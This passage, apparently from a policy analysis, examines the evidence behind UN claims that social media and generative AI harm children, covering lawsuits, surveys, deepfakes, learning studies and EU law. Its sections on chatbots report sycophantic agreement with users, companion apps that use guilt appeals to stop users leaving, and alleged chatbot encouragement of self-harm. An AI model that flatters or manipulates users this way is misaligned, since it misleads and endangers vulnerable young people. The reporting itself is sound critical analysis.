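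Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, creating a natural experiment because no researcher chose which students got access or when. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the researchers traced the damage to unfavourable comparisons with other students.

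This is some of the best evidence of harm, but it doesn't fit the department's argument well. Early Facebook had no autoplay and, for most of this period, no news feed. If it harmed students by letting them compare their lives with their classmates', a platform without infinite scroll or advertising might still harm them the same way.

It is premature to claim, as *Please Stop Sacrificing Our Children for Profit* (2025) does, that there is a "growing consensus" that social media significantly harms many children and young people. In *Applying the commercial determinants of health framework*, Halsall, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) study platforms much as public health researchers study tobacco companies, as businesses whose commercial choices affect health. This is a useful way to look for causes, but researchers still have to measure how large the effects are.

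Experiments suggest that using less social media makes the average adult slightly happier, and the effect may be larger for young women. Few experiments have studied children under 16, and few have changed a single feature, such as autoplay, and then measured mental health. There is some evidence that platform design increases use and some that use causes harm, but researchers have mostly tested these links separately and on adults.

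### How a small average can hide a large effect

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations can reflect substantial harm to a small group of teenagers. Suppose 1,000 teenagers complete a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An app worsens the scores of 50 of them by 6 points, enough to move someone from mild symptoms to moderate ones, and has no effect on the other 950. The total change is 300 points, so the average is 0.3 points per teenager, or 0.06 standard deviations.

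Suppose the app also makes 200 of the unaffected teenagers better by 1 point each, because it keeps them in touch with friends. The average falls to 0.1 points, or 0.02 standard deviations, and the app looks practically harmless, even though the 50 are as ill as before.

A typical experiment would probably miss effects this small. If researchers gave the app to 500 teenagers and withheld it from 500 similar ones, chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about 0.3 points between the groups, and the real effect would be no larger than that.

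The example shows only that a small average is compatible with serious harm to a few. The same 0.06 would appear if the app made every teenager worse by 0.3 points, a change nobody would notice. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need to measure individuals repeatedly or study people at risk.

For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing passively, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent worse, and the rest neither. The pattern resembles the example, but 10 per cent of 63 is about six teenagers, and feeling worse for an hour is much less serious than depression.

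Thai and colleagues (2023) studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half of them limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks, and their satisfaction with their appearance rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The result supports the idea that vulnerable people benefit from cutting down, though participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

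A policy for everyone, such as a daily time limit, makes most sense if the harm is widespread. If the harm affects only a few teenagers, helping them directly may do more good and take less away from those who benefit from the platforms.

### What the courts found in 2026

A court considers one person at a time, so a small average effect across a population cannot decide a case. In March a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the social media addiction cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, and had developed depression and body dysmorphia. Her lawyers criticized infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They focused on design partly because Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

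After deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that jurors split 10 to 2 on questions about negligence and found that both companies acted with malice.

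*UN and CAN warn of AI-driven global information integrity crisis*, in The Media Leader, described this as a finding that the companies had intentionally designed harmfully addictive platforms. That goes too far, because malice in California law can mean a conscious disregard for people's safety, without any wish to injure them.

According to Michigan Public, the jury had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her illness and whether defective design directly caused her distress. It did not have to find that social media was the main cause. The companies pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social media site. The verdict is consistent with both the abuse and the apps having contributed.

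In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also rejected the companies' arguments based on Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech. Her ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not that the verdict settles the science. The separation of design from content is also open to challenge, because autoplay keeps people watching only if it plays something they want to watch. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta was appealing by July.

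By early November, the Los Angeles cases had produced no second verdict on addictive design. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen also settled. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, ended the next trial by settling during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. A settlement doesn't establish who was right, and thousands of cases remain.

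Two other large awards against Meta concern different conduct, so neither is evidence that infinite scroll makes children ill. In March a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and failing to protect young users from predators. In October a judge there imposed a $25 billion penalty over statements about privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

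The largest change to design came from a case that never reached a verdict. The state attorneys general accused Meta of building features that drive compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks, and their trial began on 18 August. Eight days later they announced a settlement worth up to $17 billion over ten years, which the judge approved within hours of its filing. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have:

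- a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 am, both of which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications overnight or during school hours, unless someone changes the default;
- no counts of likes and no cosmetic surgery filters;
- the option of a feed that no algorithm personalises.

The daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This partly addresses the concern that teenagers will move to a rival app.

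Some of these changes have better evidence than others. The chronological feed experiment suggests that a non-personalised feed will reduce use among teenagers who choose it, though, as with "Take a Break", not many may do so. Hiding likes looks less promising. When Meta tested it on Instagram, its employees reported no change in overall measures of well-being, according to internal slides that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021.

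The Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the settlement does not address the cause of the harm. Katharina Kopp says in the piece that designing to hold young people's attention is "the business model working as intended". She estimates that the annual payment equals about ten days of Meta's profit, and she wants an end to all advertising and marketing aimed at minors. Amnesty International (2026) likewise calls surveillance-based business models the root cause of many human rights problems online.

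Kopp is right that Meta keeps its incentive to hold attention, and will probably look for other ways of doing so. But businesses that don't rely on advertising can have the same incentive. Netflix used autoplay for years while its revenue came from subscriptions, because customers who watch more are less likely to cancel. Loot boxes earn money directly from players. A ban on advertising to children would remove only one reason to build compulsive products, so rules on particular features remain necessary even if governments also change how platforms earn money. The EU is taking up such design practices in its proposed Digital Fairness Act.

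### The appeal to advertisers

The department hopes advertisers will push platforms to change without waiting for governments. "Advertisers have the power to help fix it," Charlotte Scaddan said in UN Geneva's *AI advertising risks fuelling information crisis, UN warns* (2026). The April brief asks them to demand records of exactly which posts their ads appeared beside, insist on independent audits, and move money towards reliable media and products with safeguards. It argues that opaque systems waste advertisers' money on fraud.

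Advertisers have good reason to want better records, which would show them what they paid for. They have much weaker reasons to want less compulsive use, because a teenager who scrolls for an extra hour sees more of their advertisements. The UN conceded part of this in its 2024 Principles, where it wrote that technology companies are unlikely to give up their business models readily.

Past pressure from advertisers has not achieved much. In July 2020 more than 1,000 advertisers boycotted Facebook over hate speech, but the company's revenue for that quarter was still 22 per cent higher than a year earlier because millions of smaller advertisers kept advertising. Coordinated pressure has since become legally riskier in the United States. The Media Leader reports that in April three of the largest advertising agency groups settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which alleged that they had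 colluded over brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. The groups promised to stop the alleged collusion.

The appeal to advertisers is more likely to work with companies that make generative AI. The United Nations notes that these companies have yet to find profitable business models and that some are turning to advertising. Advertisers may have more influence over a company that still needs to attract them. They could set conditions before AI companies come to depend on holding users' attention, which could lead to the harms to children that lawsuits against these companies already allege.

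### What platform data could settle

CADE reports that the department wants researchers to use platform data to study how recommender systems, advertising and AI products affect young users. Companies already publish libraries of the ads they carry, but the United Nations finds these inadequate for rigorous research.

Platforms can give researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy. A company can let approved researchers analyze data on its secure computers and take away only totals for large groups. Young people can also agree to share their own records, with a parent's consent where the law requires it. The EU has gone furthest in requiring platforms to provide access. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act to study risks that include harm to minors.

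Better data would first correct a measurement problem. Most studies rely on teenagers' own estimates of how long they spend online, and people are bad at judging this. Parry and colleagues (2021) compared such estimates with logged use and found a correlation of only 0.38. If the errors are random, they make any link with well-being look weaker than it is. The correlation of 0.06 in the large surveys would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.17, which is still modest but much harder to dismiss. If unhappy teenagers tend to overestimate their use, the true link could instead be weaker than the one measured.

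Platform data would be most directly useful for measuring how much each feature adds to children's use, and for which children. Companies probably know much of this already from their own tests. The results would show, for example, whether autoplay adds two minutes a day for everyone or two hours a night for one teenager in twenty. They would not show whether the extra time made anyone ill, because platforms don't record conditions such as depression. To find that out, researchers would have to link platform logs to health surveys of teenagers who agreed to take part.

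The Meta settlement creates an unusually good opportunity to test the disputed designs on some of the young people the dispute is about. Its limits apply at 17 and end at 18, so researchers could compare users just below and just above that age, before and after the limits take effect. They would have to account for users who give false ages and for other changes that come with turning 18. The settlement terms announced by the California Attorney General give extensive access to an independent auditor who reports to the states, but no such access to outside researchers.

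## How many children use AI and what harm has been measured

Researchers have studied social media for about twenty years, but they are still counting users of generative AI and collecting the first cases of harm. The UN's case relies on a handful of surveys for its claims that young people are unusually exposed and that AI adds to the harms they already face.

### Who is online

The figure of 82 per cent for people aged 15 to 24 is the share who use the internet, not AI. It comes from *Internet use remains highest among youth, yet the generational gap is shrinking* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, which put the share for everyone else at 72 per cent. That group includes children under 15 as well as adults over 24, so the ten-point gap does not compare children with adults.

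The agency also supplies the basis for the claim that young people in low-income countries are online at nearly double the rate of other people there. The ratio is 1.9, compared with 1.05 in high-income countries. It is so high partly because few older people in poor countries are online. According to ITU's *Three-quarters of 15- to 24-year-olds use the Internet* (2022), only 39 per cent of young people in low-income economies were online, so they were much less exposed than young Europeans, nearly all of whom use the internet.

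### Twenty million users in ten countries

The estimate of 20 million child AI users comes from UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026). UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers in each of ten countries: Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 38 per cent of the children had used AI at least once, ranging from 18 to 50 per cent depending on the country.

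UNICEF converted these shares into numbers of children using population data and estimates of how many children are online. For example, if a country has 10 million children aged 12 to 17, 80 per cent of them use the internet, and 40 per cent of those have tried AI, the estimate is 3.2 million. Most of the children in the ten countries live in Pakistan, Brazil and Mexico, so the total depends mainly on the surveys from those three countries.

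The figure of 20 million is almost certainly too low for today, because the surveys ended in early 2025 and left out children under 12. But it also includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once, so it doesn't measure regular use. The interviewers gave only generative AI products as examples, so the figure might not include a child who watches recommended videos every evening.

When UNICEF (2026) announced the findings on 30 June, it said that more than 2 million children, "or 1 in 10", ask AI for advice about their worries. That is a tenth of the children who use AI, and about 4 per cent of all internet-using children in the survey.

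### Three times as many or three times as fast

The same announcement said that many children were adopting AI "at rates more than three times faster" than adults. UN News opened its 12 August story on the New York youth summit with this claim, as Global Issues shows. But the underlying survey found that 38 per cent of children and 12 per cent of their parents had used AI, so children were about three times as likely to have used it. This ratio compares use at one moment, and researchers would need at least two surveys to measure the speed of adoption.

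Suppose children's use of AI had risen over the previous year from 30 to 38 per cent, and parents' use from 4 to 12 per cent. Both would have gained eight points, but parents' use would have tripled while children's grew by about a quarter. Children would still be about three times as likely as parents to have used AI.

Something similar has happened with the internet. In 2020, according to the ITU, 71 per cent of young people and 57 per cent of everyone else were online. By 2025 the figures were 82 and 72. The rest of the population gained 15 points and the young gained 11, so the group that grew faster still has lower use. (The ITU revises its estimates, so the comparison is approximate.)

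UNICEF's sentence is correct if it describes average growth since late 2022. Hardly anyone of any age used generative AI before then, so children and parents both started near zero, and children's use has since risen about three times as much as their parents'. This doesn't show that the gap is still widening.

Parents of teenagers also aren't a representative sample of adults, since few people in their early twenties have teenage children. UNICEF included only children who use the internet but mentions no such requirement for parents, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in internet use.

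The threefold gap does not appear in the United States. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 64 per cent had used chatbots and 57 per cent had used them to search for information. A few months later, Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 53 per cent of adults aged 30 to 49, an age group that includes many parents of teenagers, used chatbots to search for information.

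In the ten UNICEF countries, at least three in four parents had never used AI, which made it hard for them to supervise their children's use of it. Even in America, McClain and colleagues found that only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, well below the share of teenagers who said they did.

### Chatbots as confidants

A lawsuit or a clinical report can show that a harm is possible, and a survey can show how many children report an experience. To show that AI caused a harm, researchers need to compare children who used it with similar children who did not, and they have hardly begun to do this for children who use AI for emotional support.

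One good reason to expect some harm is that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and people like hearing that they are right. If a 14-year-old writes that all her friends secretly hate her, a sycophantic chatbot may accept the claim and help her write a message ending the friendships, instead of asking what happened, as a good friend might.

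In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, after conceding that it had become too agreeable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state quotes this admission in its lawsuit. Florida also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is less damning than it sounds, because people often ask chatbots questions to which "yes" is the right answer, and a word count can't distinguish those answers from bad advice.

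Dependence is a particular worry with companion chatbots, which are always available, remember past conversations and play a consistent character. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. These tactics increased engagement in a general sample of users. They are conversational dark patterns and fit the department's argument about design.

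The same work also cites a randomized trial with a contrary result. Researchers asked 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a reason not to call companions inherently addictive, but it doesn't rule out harm, because the people most at risk are probably those who seek out a companion, not those a researcher asks to try one.

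The most serious failures occur when a chatbot does not recognise that a child is in danger or does not direct the child to human help. Brewster and colleagues (2025) presented 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health crises. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately in more than four-fifths of conversations, but companion chatbots did so in about a fifth. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which dependent users are likely to have.

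#### How many young people confide in chatbots

In the Pew survey, 12 per cent of American teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure, 19.2 per cent, from a survey that asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Much of the difference may come from age, since about 24 per cent of those aged 18 to 21 had sought such advice, compared with only about a tenth of those aged 12 to 14.

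The practice is spreading. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, an earlier survey by the same team, found a figure of 13.1 per cent in February and March 2025, using slightly different wording. The later survey took place in November 2025.

Of the young people who had asked for such advice, 63.3 per cent had told nobody. While 91.7 per cent called the advice at least somewhat helpful, only a quarter found it very helpful, which doesn't suggest that most were infatuated with it. McBain and colleagues point out that flattery might explain some of the satisfaction, but it would be odd to assume that every satisfied user was harmed.

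These surveys measure use rather than harm, as does OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. With so many people in crisis turning to a chatbot, even a small failure rate matters, but the estimate does not show how many are better or worse off afterwards.

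*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots. Users described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and trouble at school. Users felt guilt or grief over companions they knew were artificial, so a label saying that the chatbot is a machine will probably not prevent attachment. But people with dramatic experiences are more likely to post about them, so the posts cannot be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

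#### Whether chatbots make young people worse off

Fang and colleagues (2025) found that adults who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. Their trial randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the time people spent, so loneliness could have led people to chat for longer. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of research on human-like AI, warns that findings from adults do not automatically apply to adolescents.

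Reverse causation is a serious possibility among teenagers too. According to *I am here for you* (2025), chatbots that talk like a friend appeal especially to adolescents who are already socially and emotionally vulnerable. If so, the children a bad answer could hurt most would also be the most likely to receive one.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, fairly concludes that researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not measured it as a causal effect across a population. The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy than for companion chatbots. These are different products, so companies selling companion chatbots can't use the therapy results as evidence that their own products help.

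### The lawsuits against chatbot makers

Most of the documented cases come from lawsuits, and so far they are allegations. In January 2026, Kentucky brought the first state case over harm from a chatbot, accusing Character.AI, which lets users design their own companions, of leading children to self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to Sentinel Colorado, the state claims that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, including that the chatbot gave instructions to children considering suicide.

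Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to the product.

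OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, in August. The protections may well help, but most of the conduct in the older cases predates them.

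The states are relying on consumer protection law, so they can win by proving that a company misled people about a risk, without showing how often the risk leads to injury. A win against OpenAI would therefore be better evidence about the company's honesty than about ChatGPT's average effect on teenagers.

MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that seven suits in California accuse OpenAI of wrongful death, assisted suicide, negligence and other wrongs. There are now dozens of private suits in all. In the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and isolated him from his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a conversation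 it should have stopped. It is much harder to establish whether a different response would have saved him.

### Sexual deepfakes

AI's added effect is much clearer with sexual deepfakes. Someone who wanted a sexual image of a classmate once had to get one through persuasion, pressure or theft, but an abuser can now make one from an ordinary photograph. The child may never have sent anyone an intimate picture or even spoken to the abuser, so advice to children about what they share offers little protection.

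In UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a young woman from Montenegro describes opening a message during a school break and finding a picture of her head on someone else's body. It makes little difference to a girl that such an image is fake if her classmates believe it is real. Victims of image abuse also told interviewers about shame, blackmail and years of wondering who had seen the pictures.

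#### Where the 1.2 million comes from

UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 2026) says that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been the subject of fake sexual images or videos made with AI within a year. The figure comes from the same research project as the AI use survey. Interviewers asked children how often in the past year someone had used AI to make such images or videos of them, and UNICEF counted every answer except "never" as a yes. It then applied the share of yes answers in each country to that country's population of internet-using children.

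A later breakdown in UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* covers nine countries and 1,114,012 children. The shares range from 0.4 per cent in Montenegro to 4.3 per cent in North Macedonia and average 2 per cent. The February statement put the figure at one in 25 "in some countries". Of the nine, only North Macedonia and the Dominican Republic reach that level.

Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) dropped the qualification and gave one in 25 as the rate for all 11 countries. That cannot be right, and the overall rate is about one in 50. If 1.2 million were one child in 25, the 11 countries would have only 30 million internet-using children in total, but UNICEF's figures imply nearly 60 million in nine of them alone.

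The surveys aren't precise enough to support a total as exact as 1,114,012. Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86 per cent of it. In Pakistan, 1.2 per cent of the children surveyed were counted as victims, which is roughly a dozen in a sample of about 1,000. UNICEF estimated from them that the country had 280,468 victims. If the survey is treated as a simple random sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 160,000 to 490,000.

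UNICEF warns that its figures may be too low, because a child may not know that an image exists or may not want to tell an interviewer. The figures could also be too high, because a few mistaken answers can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare experience. If one child in 100 wrongly reported the experience, as a joke or after misunderstanding the question, that would account for half of the 2 per cent average. A child who sees a doctored picture also can't always tell whether AI made it.

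In the same nine countries, UNICEF's figures for children whose sexual images someone shared without permission add up to about 800,000, fewer than for deepfakes. In Pakistan, the deepfake figure is ten times as high. This is possible because a deepfake doesn't require a real sexual image. But it would mean that a very new form of abuse had already overtaken an older one, and I would want a second survey to confirm it.

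Surveys elsewhere suggest that the problem extends beyond these countries. Thorn, an American child protection group, reported in 2025 that about 6 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 20 said they had been the target of a deepfake nude at some point in their lives. UNICEF's 2 per cent covers a single year, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

#### What hotlines count

Hotlines count reports and images, not children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, linked 4,700 of them to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it gathered for training AI models. Those reports are not evidence that people had made a million new images with AI.

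The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline whose analysts look at the material themselves, has clearer evidence. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but surely not most of it. The count is still a poor guide to the number of victims, because one offender can make many videos of one child, and some videos show no identifiable child.

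Hotlines probably miss most cases involving classmates. UNICEF found that, across 21 countries, children or others had reported fewer than 1 per cent of online sexual abuse cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline.

Making a sexual image of a child clearly wrongs the child, but researchers have not yet measured how much psychological damage deepfakes do. UNICEF found that victims of online sexual abuse were four times as likely to have suicidal thoughts and behaviours, but its measure of abuse excluded deepfakes. The finding is also a correlation, and abusers often seek out children who are already unhappy, so the abuse may not explain all of the difference.

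### False and synthetic information

About one in five American teenagers get news from chatbots, according to McClain and colleagues. A chatbot composes its answer from patterns in its training data and often from web pages it retrieves. It may attribute a claim to the wrong source or present old news as current. It also usually gives one fluent answer, rather than the list of competing pages a search engine shows.

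The most widely quoted test of chatbot news comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, whose journalists assessed about 3,000 answers in 2025. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and poor sourcing was the most common. About 20 per cent had major problems of accuracy, which is far too many for a news service. PPC Land's account of the Florida complaint makes the 45 per cent sound like an error rate by describing it as the share of answers that contain errors or misrepresent the news. The models have improved a great deal since the test, so neither figure should be used to describe chatbots in late 2026.

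AI errors matter more when children don't check for them. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* reports that only 8 per cent of high school students in one Mexican survey said they regularly verified AI's answers. A teenager in Uganda told UNICEF that "most of us normally trust ChatGPT". The Mexican figure comes without a comparison to adults, who may be no more careful.

Children see synthetic images and videos whether or not they use a chatbot. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 35 per cent of teenagers said that fake content online had misled them. The figure covers all fake content, not just content made with AI, and leaves out teenagers who never realised they had been misled.

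Surveys of children's fears are easier to find than surveys of harm. Across UNICEF's ten countries, 32 per cent of children worried about people using AI to spread false information and 34 per cent about scams. Global Issues reports that the UN human rights office also surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries, who mentioned fake images of real people among their concerns. That is about 20 children per country, too few to show how common a worry is. In any case, children who worry about these risks may be better protected than those who have never thought about them.

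Of the three kinds of harm, harm from AI-generated falsehoods has the weakest evidence. I know of no study showing that these falsehoods have left children with worse beliefs or decisions than they would otherwise have had. The comparison depends on what children would use instead of AI. A 15-year-old who stopped asking a chatbot about the news might turn to a newspaper, but might just as easily turn to a video feed.

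### What children gain

Children use AI mostly for schoolwork. In the ten UNICEF countries, 60 per cent of child users, an estimated 13 million children, had used it for homework and 24 per cent for translation. In the United States, 54 per cent of all teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, and one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. McClain and colleagues found that nearly all the teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork considered them at least somewhat helpful, but this does not show that they learned more.

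According to *Education Week*'s *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), a Stanford review looked for evidence of how AI affects learning, but only 52 of its 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that offered hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students who got hints also did much better in practice than those without AI, but about the same in the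 exam.

Results from Nigeria are more encouraging. De Simone and colleagues (2025) found that students who attended a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot and a teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test than students who did not, which is a large effect in education. However, the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

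Together, these studies support the department's focus on design more strongly than most of the evidence on harm does. The researchers tested teenagers against a control group and found that the same technology helped or hurt depending on whether it gave them the answer.

Children can also benefit from AI, so exposure to it isn't necessarily bad. About seven in ten European children have used generative AI, compared with 38 per cent of those in UNICEF's survey, and UNICEF treats less access as a disadvantage. It also found that children whose parents restricted their online activities were less likely to have used AI, which it sees as a drawback of too much restriction. That may be true for a 16-year-old who needs help with chemistry, but the survey doesn't show that the restricted children learned less or were less safe.

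Emotional support from a chatbot should be compared with the help a child would otherwise get. About four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health care. Without a chatbot, some of them would talk to a parent or friend, and would probably be better off, but others would talk to nobody. Yet in McBain and colleagues' survey, 28 per cent of the young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19 per cent overall. Many of them seem to use chatbots in addition to professional care, and their doctors may not know.

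## Whether the rules lag behind the risks

The claim in most of the headlines is that AI rules lag behind the risks to children. In December 2026 this is true in most countries of children who confide in chatbots. It is much less true of sexual deepfakes, since the European Union has just banned AI systems that make them. But "lagging" can mean four different things:

- no rule exists, so a legislature has to write one;
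- a rule exists but does not cover the product, so someone has to widen it;
- a rule covers the product but nobody enforces it, so a regulator needs more staff, evidence or determination;
- a regulator enforces the rule but children are no safer, so the rule itself needs changing.

The department asks governments for new laws, which can fill gaps but won't help a regulator that is not using the laws it already has.

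### What EU law already covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied in stages since February 2025. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk and light ones on the rest. Many chatbots belong to a limited-risk group whose makers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* explains. This disclosure does little for teenagers who already know that.

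The bans could help her more. They cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits a vulnerability such as young age, in ways that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that this test often excludes psychological harm. But the Act's preamble lists psychological health among the interests it protects, so the wording is less of an obstacle than BEUC suggests. The harder problem is that a regulator would have to prove that a particular design distorted a child's behaviour and was likely to do her significant harm, and researchers have barely begun to study these effects.

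Children's groups pointed out this gap before the AI Act was final. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), Eurochild asked negotiators to class as high-risk any AI meant to shape children's education or their "cognitive and emotional development". The final Act does this for some uses in education, such as marking and admissions, but not for companion chatbots.

Schools will have to wait for those protections too. The EU has postponed the education rules by 16 months, to December 2027, partly because the technical standards to help companies comply were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

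The EU made this delay through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that also closed a gap on sexual deepfakes by banning some AI systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced the package's approval in June. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the ban covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

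Whether this was slow depends on the starting point. In January 2026, people caused an international outcry by using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to digitally undress women and children in photographs. The ban began to apply eleven months later, which is fast for the EU. But DeepNude, an app that did this to photographs of women, had appeared in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban. The ban will also do little about free software that people run on their own computers, because there may be no company to fine.

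The Digital Services Act (DSA) contains a broader duty to children. Since 2024, it has required online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026) reports in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, added more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025.

The DSA's main weakness on chatbots is that it may not cover all of them. It defines an online platform as a service that stores what users post and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that definition well. In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) was still asking the EU to clarify that the DSA covers all chatbots and to designate the largest ones as search engines, which would put them under the strictest duties. In the same month Negreiro and Anaç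 (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions and that very few countries had proposed one.

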